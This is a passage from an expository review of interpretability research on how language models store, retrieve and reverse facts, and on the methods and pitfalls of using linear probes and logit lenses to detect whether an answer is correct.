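
All these gains are far smaller than the rise from 9.7% to 96.6%. The training lasted only 100 steps, and the models had already been trained on a huge amount of varied text. That earlier training may have given them much of the benefit that the small network got from the celebrity data.

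Rewording is nonetheless now common practice. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) generates 200 to 300 varied documents per language about each invented entity, citing Part 3.1 as the reason. *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025) describes a commercial-scale language model whose developers reworded facts in many ways.

### Retrieving a fact and using it

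A model can state a fact when asked for it and still fail to use it in a slightly different question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested this in Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, starting with a network trained on the five varied biographies. That network could learn to give nearly everyone's birth month and 98% of people's majors. They fine-tuned it to say whether a person's birth month was an even number. They also gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score and fine-tuned the network to say which of two people had the luckier major. Some versions answered directly, while others learned to write down the month or majors first.

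| Question | People in fine-tuning | Answering directly | Writing the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 10,000 | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Is the birth month even? | 50,000 | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Whose major is luckier? | 50,000 | 53.9% | 99.6% |

Guessing would score about 50% on each. Nearly all the errors of the version that wrote the month first came from writing the wrong month. With 10,000 people in fine-tuning, it wrote the right month 91.0% of the time. If it classified all of those correctly and guessed on the rest, it would score 91.0% + 9.0% × 50% = 95.5%, close to its actual score of 94.2%.

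Practice at writing the fact first did not improve direct answers. On the question about majors, a network trained both to write the fact first and to answer directly scored 55.0% when it had to answer directly. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models can't efficiently learn even a single step of this kind without writing out the fact. The network did learn to answer the question about even months with 50,000 examples, but that is far more than twelve months should require. For majors, a network in a larger experiment barely beat guessing after 2.5 million examples.

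Networks that could give a full birth date sometimes did badly when asked only for the year, even though this required no calculation. The year comes last in a date like "October 2, 1996", and the networks seemed to need to produce the month and day first. A wrong answer about the year is therefore weak evidence that the network hasn't stored the date.

### Facts in reverse

When Allen-Zhu and Li gave the network all six of a person's attributes and asked only for the first name, its accuracy was near zero. This was true even with five varied biographies per person, and even when the original training included similar questions. Accuracy improved only when the biographies put some attributes before the name.

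Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found the same failure in a much larger model, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They fine-tuned it on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In 30 of the facts the name always came before the description, and in another 30 it always came after. Each of these 60 facts appeared in 30 wordings that kept its order. Other facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible.

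| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the model received a description that had always followed the name in training, it gave the correct name no detectably higher probability than a random name from the same dataset, so neither greedy decoding nor unlucky sampling can explain the failure. The model can reverse a statement that appears in its prompt, so the problem is in how training stores the fact or how the question retrieves it. Rewording the fact in training had not helped because all 30 wordings put the name before the description.

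Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This comparison is less controlled, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training text, and GPT-4 may have learned to withhold information about private individuals. The original Llama models, which were not trained to withhold such information, showed a similar gap.

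Training on one order still produces the same result in models newer than GPT-4. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 4B on some facts in one order and others in both orders. Accuracy stayed near zero when the model was tested in reverse on the facts it had seen in only one order. These tests measure recall, and a frontier model may still recognise a reversed answer that it can't produce.

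In Part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li called the failure a fundamental limitation of generative language models. That now looks too strong if it means that no change in training can help. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, which greatly improved results on reversed questions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on such questions from near zero to 50% by changing its fine-tuning data.

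Coda-Forno and colleagues changed the training task instead. They preceded each sentence with a copy that had some words hidden, so that Gemma had to fill in the gaps. Gemma then got 45.0% of reversed facts right on the invented celebrities from the original reversal experiment. BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, got 86.4%. Both scores fell to zero if the hidden words never included the name that the reversed question asks for, so the training had to make the model predict that name from the rest of the sentence at least some of the time.

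A model shouldn't reverse everything it reads. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a statement does not always give a valid one. For example, "A trumpet is an instrument" is true, but an instrument need not be a trumpet.

A model that answers in both directions may still store each direction separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the hidden states from which their successful models produced the two answers. Averaged over 20 facts, the states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. They also subtracted one state from the other and trained a linear probe to distinguish these differences from the differences between unrelated facts. For Gemma, the probe could not tell the two kinds of difference apart. They take this as a sign that the models store the two directions as separate entries,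 though a nonlinear link between them remains possible.

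## How a question reaches a stored fact inside the network

To answer a question from memory, a model has to bring a fact from its weights into its hidden states and carry it to the position where it writes the answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced this process in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), using short prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct continuation is "Apple". They studied two older models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly.

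The part of each layer that brings in information from earlier positions is the attention sublayer, and the other part is the MLP sublayer, a small nonlinear network. The layer adds both results to the existing hidden state:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Only attention moves information between token positions, so researchers can block it at chosen places to find where an answer depends on that movement. They can also set the output of an attention or feed-forward layer to zero and see what is lost.

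### From subject to answer

In Geva and colleagues' account, a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" in three steps. Early MLP sublayers first add information about Beats Music to the hidden state at the last token of its name. Information about the relation, "is owned by", then reaches the last position of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract "Apple" from the hidden state for Beats Music.

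To test the enrichment step, they converted the subject's hidden state into scores for every token in the vocabulary and took the top 50. They then measured the share of these tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to almost half. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top tokens included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark". Zeroing the MLP outputs at the subject's position in ten consecutive early layers cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

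They traced the two routes to the last position by blocking its attention to chosen words over a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. Information about the relation therefore seems to arrive before information about the subject.

In the extraction step, at least one attention sublayer's output at the last position had the eventual answer as its top token in 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP sublayers. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention was not simply copying the top token from there. Extraction also depended on enrichment. When attention received the subject's hidden states from earlier layers, the extraction rate fell by as much as half.

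A model could therefore miss the Boardwalk question in several ways. The early layers might add nothing about Oasis to the representation of the club's name, or attention might extract a different band. But Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so their results don't show how often each step fails.

Later work supports the outline better than the details. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP sublayers matter in GPT-type models, but finds that factual associations in Alibaba's Qwen models are concentrated more in attention. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), which studies questions with several right answers, suggests that attention carries information about the subject to the last position, where late MLP sublayers may use it to promote an answer. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026)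 reviews other studies that find several mechanisms whose contributions add together. It is probably unsafe to assume that one type of sublayer stores facts and the other retrieves them.

### Predicting accuracy from a name

If the hidden state at a subject's name contains much of what a model can recall about the subject, that state should indicate how well the model will answer questions about it. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tested this with 3,472 subjects from PopQA and about five questions on each. They gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by a name, such as Napoleon, and averaged the hidden states at the end of the name from three layers about three-quarters of the way through the network. A simple probe used this average to predict the share of questions about the subject that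 the model would answer correctly.

On subjects the probe was not trained on, its predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models, which means they account for about 34% to 46% of the variation between subjects. Views of a subject's Wikipedia page correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32. Raw view counts may be an unfairly weak comparison, because a few famous subjects get far more views than the rest. In a separate test on biographies written by Vicuna 13B, a logarithmic measure of popularity correlated with factual accuracy at 0.65, almost equal to the probe's 0.66.

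When Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA 2 on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects, the probe's scores for those subjects rose, while its scores for others tended to fall. This suggests that the probe responds to what a model has learned. But it predicts the model's average accuracy over several questions, so it doesn't show which facts the model encodes. The probe is also trained on whether the model answered correctly, so a low score could mean either that the model never learned about the subject or that it can't retrieve what it learned.

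### Reading the middle layers

Geva and colleagues' token counts rely on a method now called the logit lens. It takes a hidden state h from a middle layer and treats it as if it came from the last:

logit lens: logits = U · norm(h)

Here U is the table of weights the model normally applies after its last layer, and norm is the rescaling just before U. Using the logit lens amounts to skipping all the remaining layers.

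The logit lens works fairly well for GPT-2 but poorly for some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token at that position. The lens also gives some tokens systematically more probability than the last layer does. This bias was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, whereas the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models the paper compared differed by less than 0.01 bits on the same measure.

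One cause is that layers can represent the same information differently, while U is suited only to the last layer's representation. If the logit lens doesn't show "Oasis" at layer 15, the name may still be encoded there in a form that can't be decoded with U.

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

tuned lens: logits = U · norm(Ah + b)

Training the tuned lens adjusts the matrix A and the vector b so that the lens's output matches the model's final probabilities as closely as possible, and leaves the model unchanged. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens in all the models tested and was much less biased. Because it is trained to match the model's output and not the right answer, training does little to teach it facts that the model lacks.

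The same target can make the tuned lens's readings misleading. The correction may learn to perform some of the later layers' computation, so the lens can show an answer before the model has computed it. If the model is going to write "Blur", the training also favours reading "Blur" from earlier layers, even if those layers contain equally good information about Oasis.

### A probe against the model's own output map

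In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare a linear probe with the logit lens at every layer. They study whether a model's training included a particular text, and take their measurements on the next token in maths solutions and other passages. They don't test answers to factual questions, but the same calculation could apply to a stored fact.

Each predictor's loss is the same penalty as in the definition of usable information, but in nats (about 1.44 bits each). The baseline predictor ignores the hidden state and uses only how often each token occurs. Averaged over many tokens, the scores at a given layer are:

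D = baseline loss − probe loss
U = baseline loss − logit lens loss
G = D − U = logit lens loss − probe loss

Here U is a score, not the table of weights above. D measures what the probe can recover, which estimates the information usable by linear predictors. U measures what the model's own output map exposes. If the baseline loss is 5 nats, the probe's is 2 and the logit lens's is 6, then D is 3, U is −1 and the gap G is 4. U can be negative because the logit lens is not fitted to that layer and may do worse than the baseline.

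Before further training, D was already positive in the models' early layers, while U started below zero and caught up in later layers. Much of the early gap reflects a mismatch between the hidden states and the output map. Dai and colleagues therefore focus on how training changes the gap rather than on its absolute size. They avoid the tuned lens because its version of U exceeded D at every layer, making the gap negative.

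The gap means something different at the last layer. A positive gap at a middle layer shows that the probe can extract information the output map can't yet decode, but the remaining layers may still convert that information into an answer. After the last layer, the logit lens is the model's output, so U measures what the model exposes. The probe is at a disadvantage there because researchers fit it to a small sample and sometimes restrict its complexity. Dai and colleagues therefore expect a negative gap, which would reflect the probe's limits rather than a lack of information in the hidden state. A positive gap at the last layer would be more informative than one at a middle layer, because no later layer could close it.

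D can also understate what a middle layer contains. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a two-layer network to do division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output map with a small nonlinear network. In some runs, this output stage was about 95% accurate, while a linear probe on the same hidden states was about 20% accurate. They argue that a linear output map can use only linearly readable information, but that this limit does not apply to the middle layers.

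Training can change U while barely affecting D. In Dai and colleagues' main experiments, further training changed D by at most 0.10 nats but lowered U by as much as 0.83 nats. The largest falls came from reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for reconstructing particular texts. At the last layer, U fell by 0.18 to 0.20 nats less for solutions the model had already trained on than for others, with no comparable difference in D. The samples were small, with 32 or 64 problems per run.

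### When later layers make the answer worse

Later layers usually improve a prediction, but they can also spoil it. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 examples of a classification task, such as labelling the sentiment of a sentence, before asking them to classify a new text. In some prompts, they swapped the labels consistently, so that every example had the wrong one. They then switched off parts of the network's later layers. These are GPT-J's average scores on 14 datasets:

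| Part switched off after layer 16 | Wrong labels in the examples | Right labels in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Attention and MLP sublayers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| MLP only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Attention caused nearly all of the harm. Halawi and colleagues found attention heads (separate units within an attention sublayer) that copied labels from the false examples. Removing five of these heads closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between prompts with right and wrong labels. When the labels were wrong, all 11 models they tested did better at some intermediate layer than at the last. In a similar test, however, the improvement for the larger GPT-NeoX was under one percentage point and within the margin of error.

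Halawi and colleagues conjecture that the model represents the right answer internally but imitates the wrong examples in its prompt. A prompt with 40 consistently swapped labels could also be read as an instruction to swap the next one, in which case the final layers are following the user's request. When the example labels were correct, accuracy tended to rise with depth. The experiment shows that later layers can override a better intermediate answer, but it gives no reason to expect this when a model answers an ordinary factual question.

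### When an intermediate answer arrives too late

A two-step question can fail even when the model knows both facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs to find John Lennon before it can find Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) collected such questions and removed those a model could answer with part of the question missing. They compared the questions a model got right with those it got wrong despite answering each step correctly when asked separately.

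Patchscopes, the method used to find where Lennon appeared, copies a hidden state into a separate prompt that encourages the model to describe what the state represents. Lennon, the link between the two facts, typically became readable in the early layers at the word "Imagine". On questions the model got right, Yoko Ono appeared in later layers, at the end of the prompt.

Biran and colleagues suggest that some questions fail because the model identifies the bridge only after the layers that store the second fact. The model may store "John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono" in its early layers, but each layer runs only once per token, so if the model identifies Lennon after those layers, it can't go back to look up his spouse. This would also help explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's networks did so much better when they wrote down a fact before using it, since the written fact enters the network again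 at the first layer.

They tested the idea with back-patching. They recorded a hidden state at one layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the state at the same position in an earlier layer. This let the model process the state again with layers it had already used.

| Model | Layers | Bridge first readable: right answers | Bridge first readable: wrong answers | Wrong answers recovered, patching at "Imagine" | Wrong answers recovered, patching at the end |
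|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63.2% | 61.8% |

The recovery rates are upper limits. A question counts as recovered if any combination of source and target layer produces the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such combinations. Some may succeed by chance, and nobody can choose the right one without already knowing the answer. The timing difference is also inconsistent across models, since the bridge appeared later on wrong answers in four of them but slightly earlier in the other two.

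*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) provides better evidence for a time limit. Shi inserted a model's own hidden state for the correct bridge into a two-step question, one layer at a time. In two Qwen models, inserting it in the early to middle layers raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, but inserting it in late layers failed. Even naming the bridge in the question gave only 22–34%, so early insertion achieved most of the possible gain. Yu and colleagues (2025), cited in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026), also improved answers to multi-step questions by letting lower layers attend to higher ones.

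The step-by-step account fits longer questions less well. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. On Llama 3 8B's four-step questions, on average, the final answer became readable at the end of the prompt at layer 4.2, before the first bridge became readable at the subject at layer 5.6. The paper found no such reversal on two-step questions. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. Some of the early answers may come from a direct association between the subject and the answer, which Biran and colleagues tried to filter out.

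Two-step questions can also fail for reasons other than timing. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) links success on these questions to whether a model represents the bridge in the same way across contexts. Shi found a similar problem with facts learned in fine-tuning. A model that had learned a person's new country of citizenship could almost always name the country but often failed to name that country's head of state when the question mentioned only the person. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden state at "the country she is a citizen of" was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions.

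Replacing that hidden state with the model's own state for the new country roughly doubled accuracy, while inserting the state for an unrelated country did not help. Shi then changed the fine-tuning to make the two states more similar. Accuracy on 213 such questions rose from 30% to 71%, compared with 54% for the same kinds of question about facts the model had learned in its original training.

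## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

To build a probe that judges whether an answer is correct, researchers typically take these steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers and pair each with a candidate answer, either from a list or from the model itself.
2. Label each candidate correct or incorrect.
3. Run the model on each question and candidate, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position.
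4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels from the hidden states.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other layers and positions, and keep the combination that does best on a separate set of facts.
6. Test that one probe on facts that played no part in the earlier steps.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this form of the probe:

probability that the answer is correct = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (h − μ)))

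The linear probe's weighted sum is w · (h − μ), where h is the hidden state, μ is the average hidden state in the training set, and w is the list of coefficients. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so w has 4,096 coefficients. Researchers often call w a "truth direction".

Many papers report the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

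If the model wrote the candidate answers, the probe is predicting the model's own mistakes, and it might do this even if the hidden state contains nothing about the right answer. For example, the hidden state could indicate that "Blur" is a guess without containing any information about Oasis, the right answer.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A powerful enough probe can succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a language model older than BERT, by probing for parts of speech. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo couldn't have learned these tags, so the probe had to memorise them. They then calculated:

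selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large nonlinear one can memorise nearly everything. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

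The same control can be adapted to facts. Suppose a probe judges candidate answers to music questions with 84% accuracy. As a control, the researcher randomly labels each band "correct" or "incorrect", keeps that label in every question, and trains a new probe on these labels. If 60% of the test items name a band that also appeared in training, a probe that memorises names perfectly will score

0.60 × 100% + 0.40 × 50% = 80%

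and selectivity is only 4 points. If the researcher instead tests only on new bands, the control score falls to 50%. A real score of 75% would then give a selectivity of 25 points and would be better evidence than the original 84%. Low selectivity does not prove that the probe memorised the real labels, only that it could have.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the control is a different kind of task from the real one. It gives "love" the same tag whether the word is a noun or a verb, so the best way to solve it is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity seemed misleading. Its method, which replaces the usual probe with a prompt to the model, scored 74.48% on random tags. That made it the least selective method, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must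 come entirely from the probe.

Controls can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's written reasoning would help the model answer correctly without that reasoning. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. To test for this, one control shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For stored facts, a researcher could shuffle labels among questions of the same type, such as those about bands' first gigs, to check that the probe isn't just detecting which types are easy.

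### How much effort the probe needs

Selectivity depends on the probe's settings, as the table shows. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block uncompressed. Both of them train the same probe on it, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

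L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | its hidden states, probe trained on earlier blocks)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and K is the number of possible labels.

For example, suppose Alice sends 1,000 labels, each "correct" or "incorrect", in blocks of 100, 700 and 200. The first block takes 100 bits. If the probe learns enough from it that each later label needs only 0.5 bits, the total is 100 + 350 + 100 = 550 bits. If the probe learns nothing until it has seen 800 labels, the total is 100 + 700 + 100 = 900 bits. The final probes may be equally accurate, but the answer is much easier to learn from the hidden states in the first case.

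With a large nonlinear probe on ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov got accuracies of 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The description lengths differed much more, at 96,000 bits for the real tags and 515,000 for the random ones. On ELMo's input layer, which represents each word the same way in every context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), giving a selectivity of −2.6 points. The real tags still had the shorter description, at 173,000 bits against 302,000.

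### Information the model does not need

A probe can also find information that does not help the model with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some networks, every main verb in the training sentences was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes of these networks still identified the tense of new sentences 78% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores were within two percentage points of those for networks trained on the same amount of text in mixed tenses.

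Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, but was still about the same whether or not the training sentences varied in tense. In another experiment, the task was to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted an irrelevant "c" into a random half of the strings, and a probe still detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance.

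Likewise, the hidden state at the word "Boardwalk" might contain the name "Oasis" without the model using it, and no control on the probe can rule this out. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also urge care about what to conclude from the presence of information in a network. Testing whether the model uses the information requires editing the hidden state, as Harding proposed.

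### Leaks between training and test facts

Ravichander and colleagues kept the words associated with each property from appearing in both the training and test sets. This is harder with facts because the same fact can be worded in different ways. A random split may put "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" in one set and "The Boardwalk hosted the first Oasis gig" in the other. Even if the sets contain different facts, a probe may learn that answers about Napoleon are usually right and then be tested on more questions about him. Keeping all questions about a subject in one set prevents this, and keeping all questions of the same type in one set is stricter.

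Choosing the layer on the test set also inflates the score. Suppose a model has 32 layers and the probe on each layer performs at chance, with 50% accuracy. If the probes were independent, the best of them would score about 57% on average on 200 test items. The inflation would usually be smaller in practice, because probes on neighbouring layers make similar errors. Choosing the layer on a separate set of facts avoids the problem.

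### Plausibility and uncertainty

A probe may detect something that merely tends to accompany correct answers. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama 3.1 8B, these probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, meaning that they almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds of statement.

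We would expect this if the early probes detect only whether the city and country belong together. Such a probe doesn't detect truth in general, but the result is still evidence that the model encodes a fact, the link between Paris and France. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Levinstein and Herrmann found the same failure on negation in earlier probes. It also cites Marks and Tegmark's warning that such probes may identify features that only correlate with truth in their training data.

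When the model wrote the answers, the probe may be detecting the model's uncertainty. A good baseline is the probability the model assigned to its own answer, which requires no access to the hidden states. Another is a probe on the question alone, which can separate easy questions from hard ones but can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Even simple features of the written answer sometimes match a probe's accuracy.

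### Why a probe can miss a fact

A low score can be just as misleading, for example when the probe is tested at a poorly chosen layer. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple facts were nearly perfect by the early to middle layers, while probes for arithmetic statements such as "37 + 15 = 52" did well only much later. A test at a single early layer might wrongly suggest that the model can't tell right sums from wrong ones.

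A probe's accuracy can depend even more on which token it reads. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions in free text, then trained probes to predict which answers were correct. In a reply like "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the important token is the exact answer, "Hartford", but earlier studies typically probed the last token. On Winobias, a set of questions about which person a pronoun refers to, a probe of Llama 3 8B had an AUC of 0.59 at the last token and 0.91 at the exact answer.

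A linear probe will also miss information that is encoded nonlinearly, such as the exclusive-or of two bits. Too little training data can have the same effect. With 4,096 coefficients, a linear probe can usually fit a few hundred labels perfectly even if they are random, so it may learn nothing that carries over to new facts. If its score on new facts is still rising with more training examples, the hidden states probably contain more information than the probe has found.

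The training examples may also lack variety. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a truth probe that failed although the truth was linearly decodable. A second probe, trained on a mix of contexts, recovered the truth from the last layer with an AUC of 1.000. The second probe also had more training data, including labelled examples of a kind the first lacked, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

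### What the exact answer adds

Orgad and colleagues' results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the models answered from memory, help to separate knowledge from uncertainty. These are AUCs for predicting whether an answer was correct:

| Model | Best score from output logits or probabilities | Probe at end of question | Probe at last token | Probe at exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
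| Mistral 7B | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The probe at the end of the question does fairly well even though the model has not yet written any answer. It can only be detecting how likely the model is to answer correctly, which probably explains much of the success at the other positions too.

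In the two models without instruction tuning, the probe at the exact answer does no better than the model's own probabilities. It does better in the instruction-tuned versions because the model's output is a worse guide to whether the answer is right, while the probe's AUC is almost unchanged. Dai and colleagues saw a similar pattern after further training.

The probe's advantage is clearer on other tasks. For Mistral 7B without instruction tuning, the probe reached 0.96 on arithmetic word problems and 0.89 on Winobias, while the best scores from the output were 0.84 and 0.58.

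Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to predict the pattern of answers from the hidden states of the greedy answer. The probes did well at identifying questions that drew more than ten different answers, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90. They did much worse at identifying questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.67. This suggests that consistent errors, which a probe would be most useful for catching, are harder to detect from the hidden states than scattered guessing.

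### Letting the probe choose

A stricter test asks whether the probe can pick the right answer from several to the same question, since it can't succeed just by spotting easy questions. Orgad and colleagues had their probe choose among the 30 samples. These are the shares of TriviaQA questions answered correctly:

| Model | Greedy answer | Most common of 30 | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 65% | 62% |
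| Mistral 7B Instruct | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | 68% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 69% | 71% | 73% |

The probe beat a majority vote only in the instruction-tuned models, the same models in which it predicted errors better than the output did. On arithmetic word problems, it beat a majority vote by a larger margin, 11 to 13 points, for both versions of Mistral, but showed no gain for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

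Orgad and colleagues emphasise the questions where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral 7B Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, and the probe correctly picked "Blaenavon". On questions of this type where the right answer appeared at least once, the probe chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 11% for greedy decoding and 0% for a majority vote.

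That comparison overstates the probe's advantage. The questions were selected because the model's most common answer is wrong, so a majority vote has to score zero on them, and any method that tends to avoid common answers would do well. Such a method would do worse on other questions, as the probe did. On questions that the model mostly answered correctly, the probe's choice was right 89% of the time, compared with 99% for a majority vote. The overall gain of four points is a fairer measure, and it still suggests that this model's hidden states contain some information about the right answer that its most common answer doesn't reflect.

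### When probes fail on new tasks

If a probe detects truth in general, it should work on tasks it was not trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above 0.5, but they rarely beat a score based only on the model's output logits. The scoring was also lenient, because it counted a reversed ranking as a success. Probes transferred to some extent between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode truthfulness in several separate ways.

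Other studies measure the cosine of the angle between the coefficient vectors of probes trained on different tasks (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions from three question sets in five models and found no cosine above 0.31, with most below 0.17. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found nearly perpendicular directions, and its probes transferred poorly to a target task even when trained on all the other tasks.

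Small cosines between probes are weaker evidence of separate encodings than they seem. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so even the maximum of 0.10 that *Correctness Is a Direction* reports for Llama 3.1 8B may reflect something shared. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) also studied hidden states that have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100, which means two probes can differ greatly along the other dimensions without making different predictions. When they weighted each direction by how much the hidden states vary along it, similarity between probes explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

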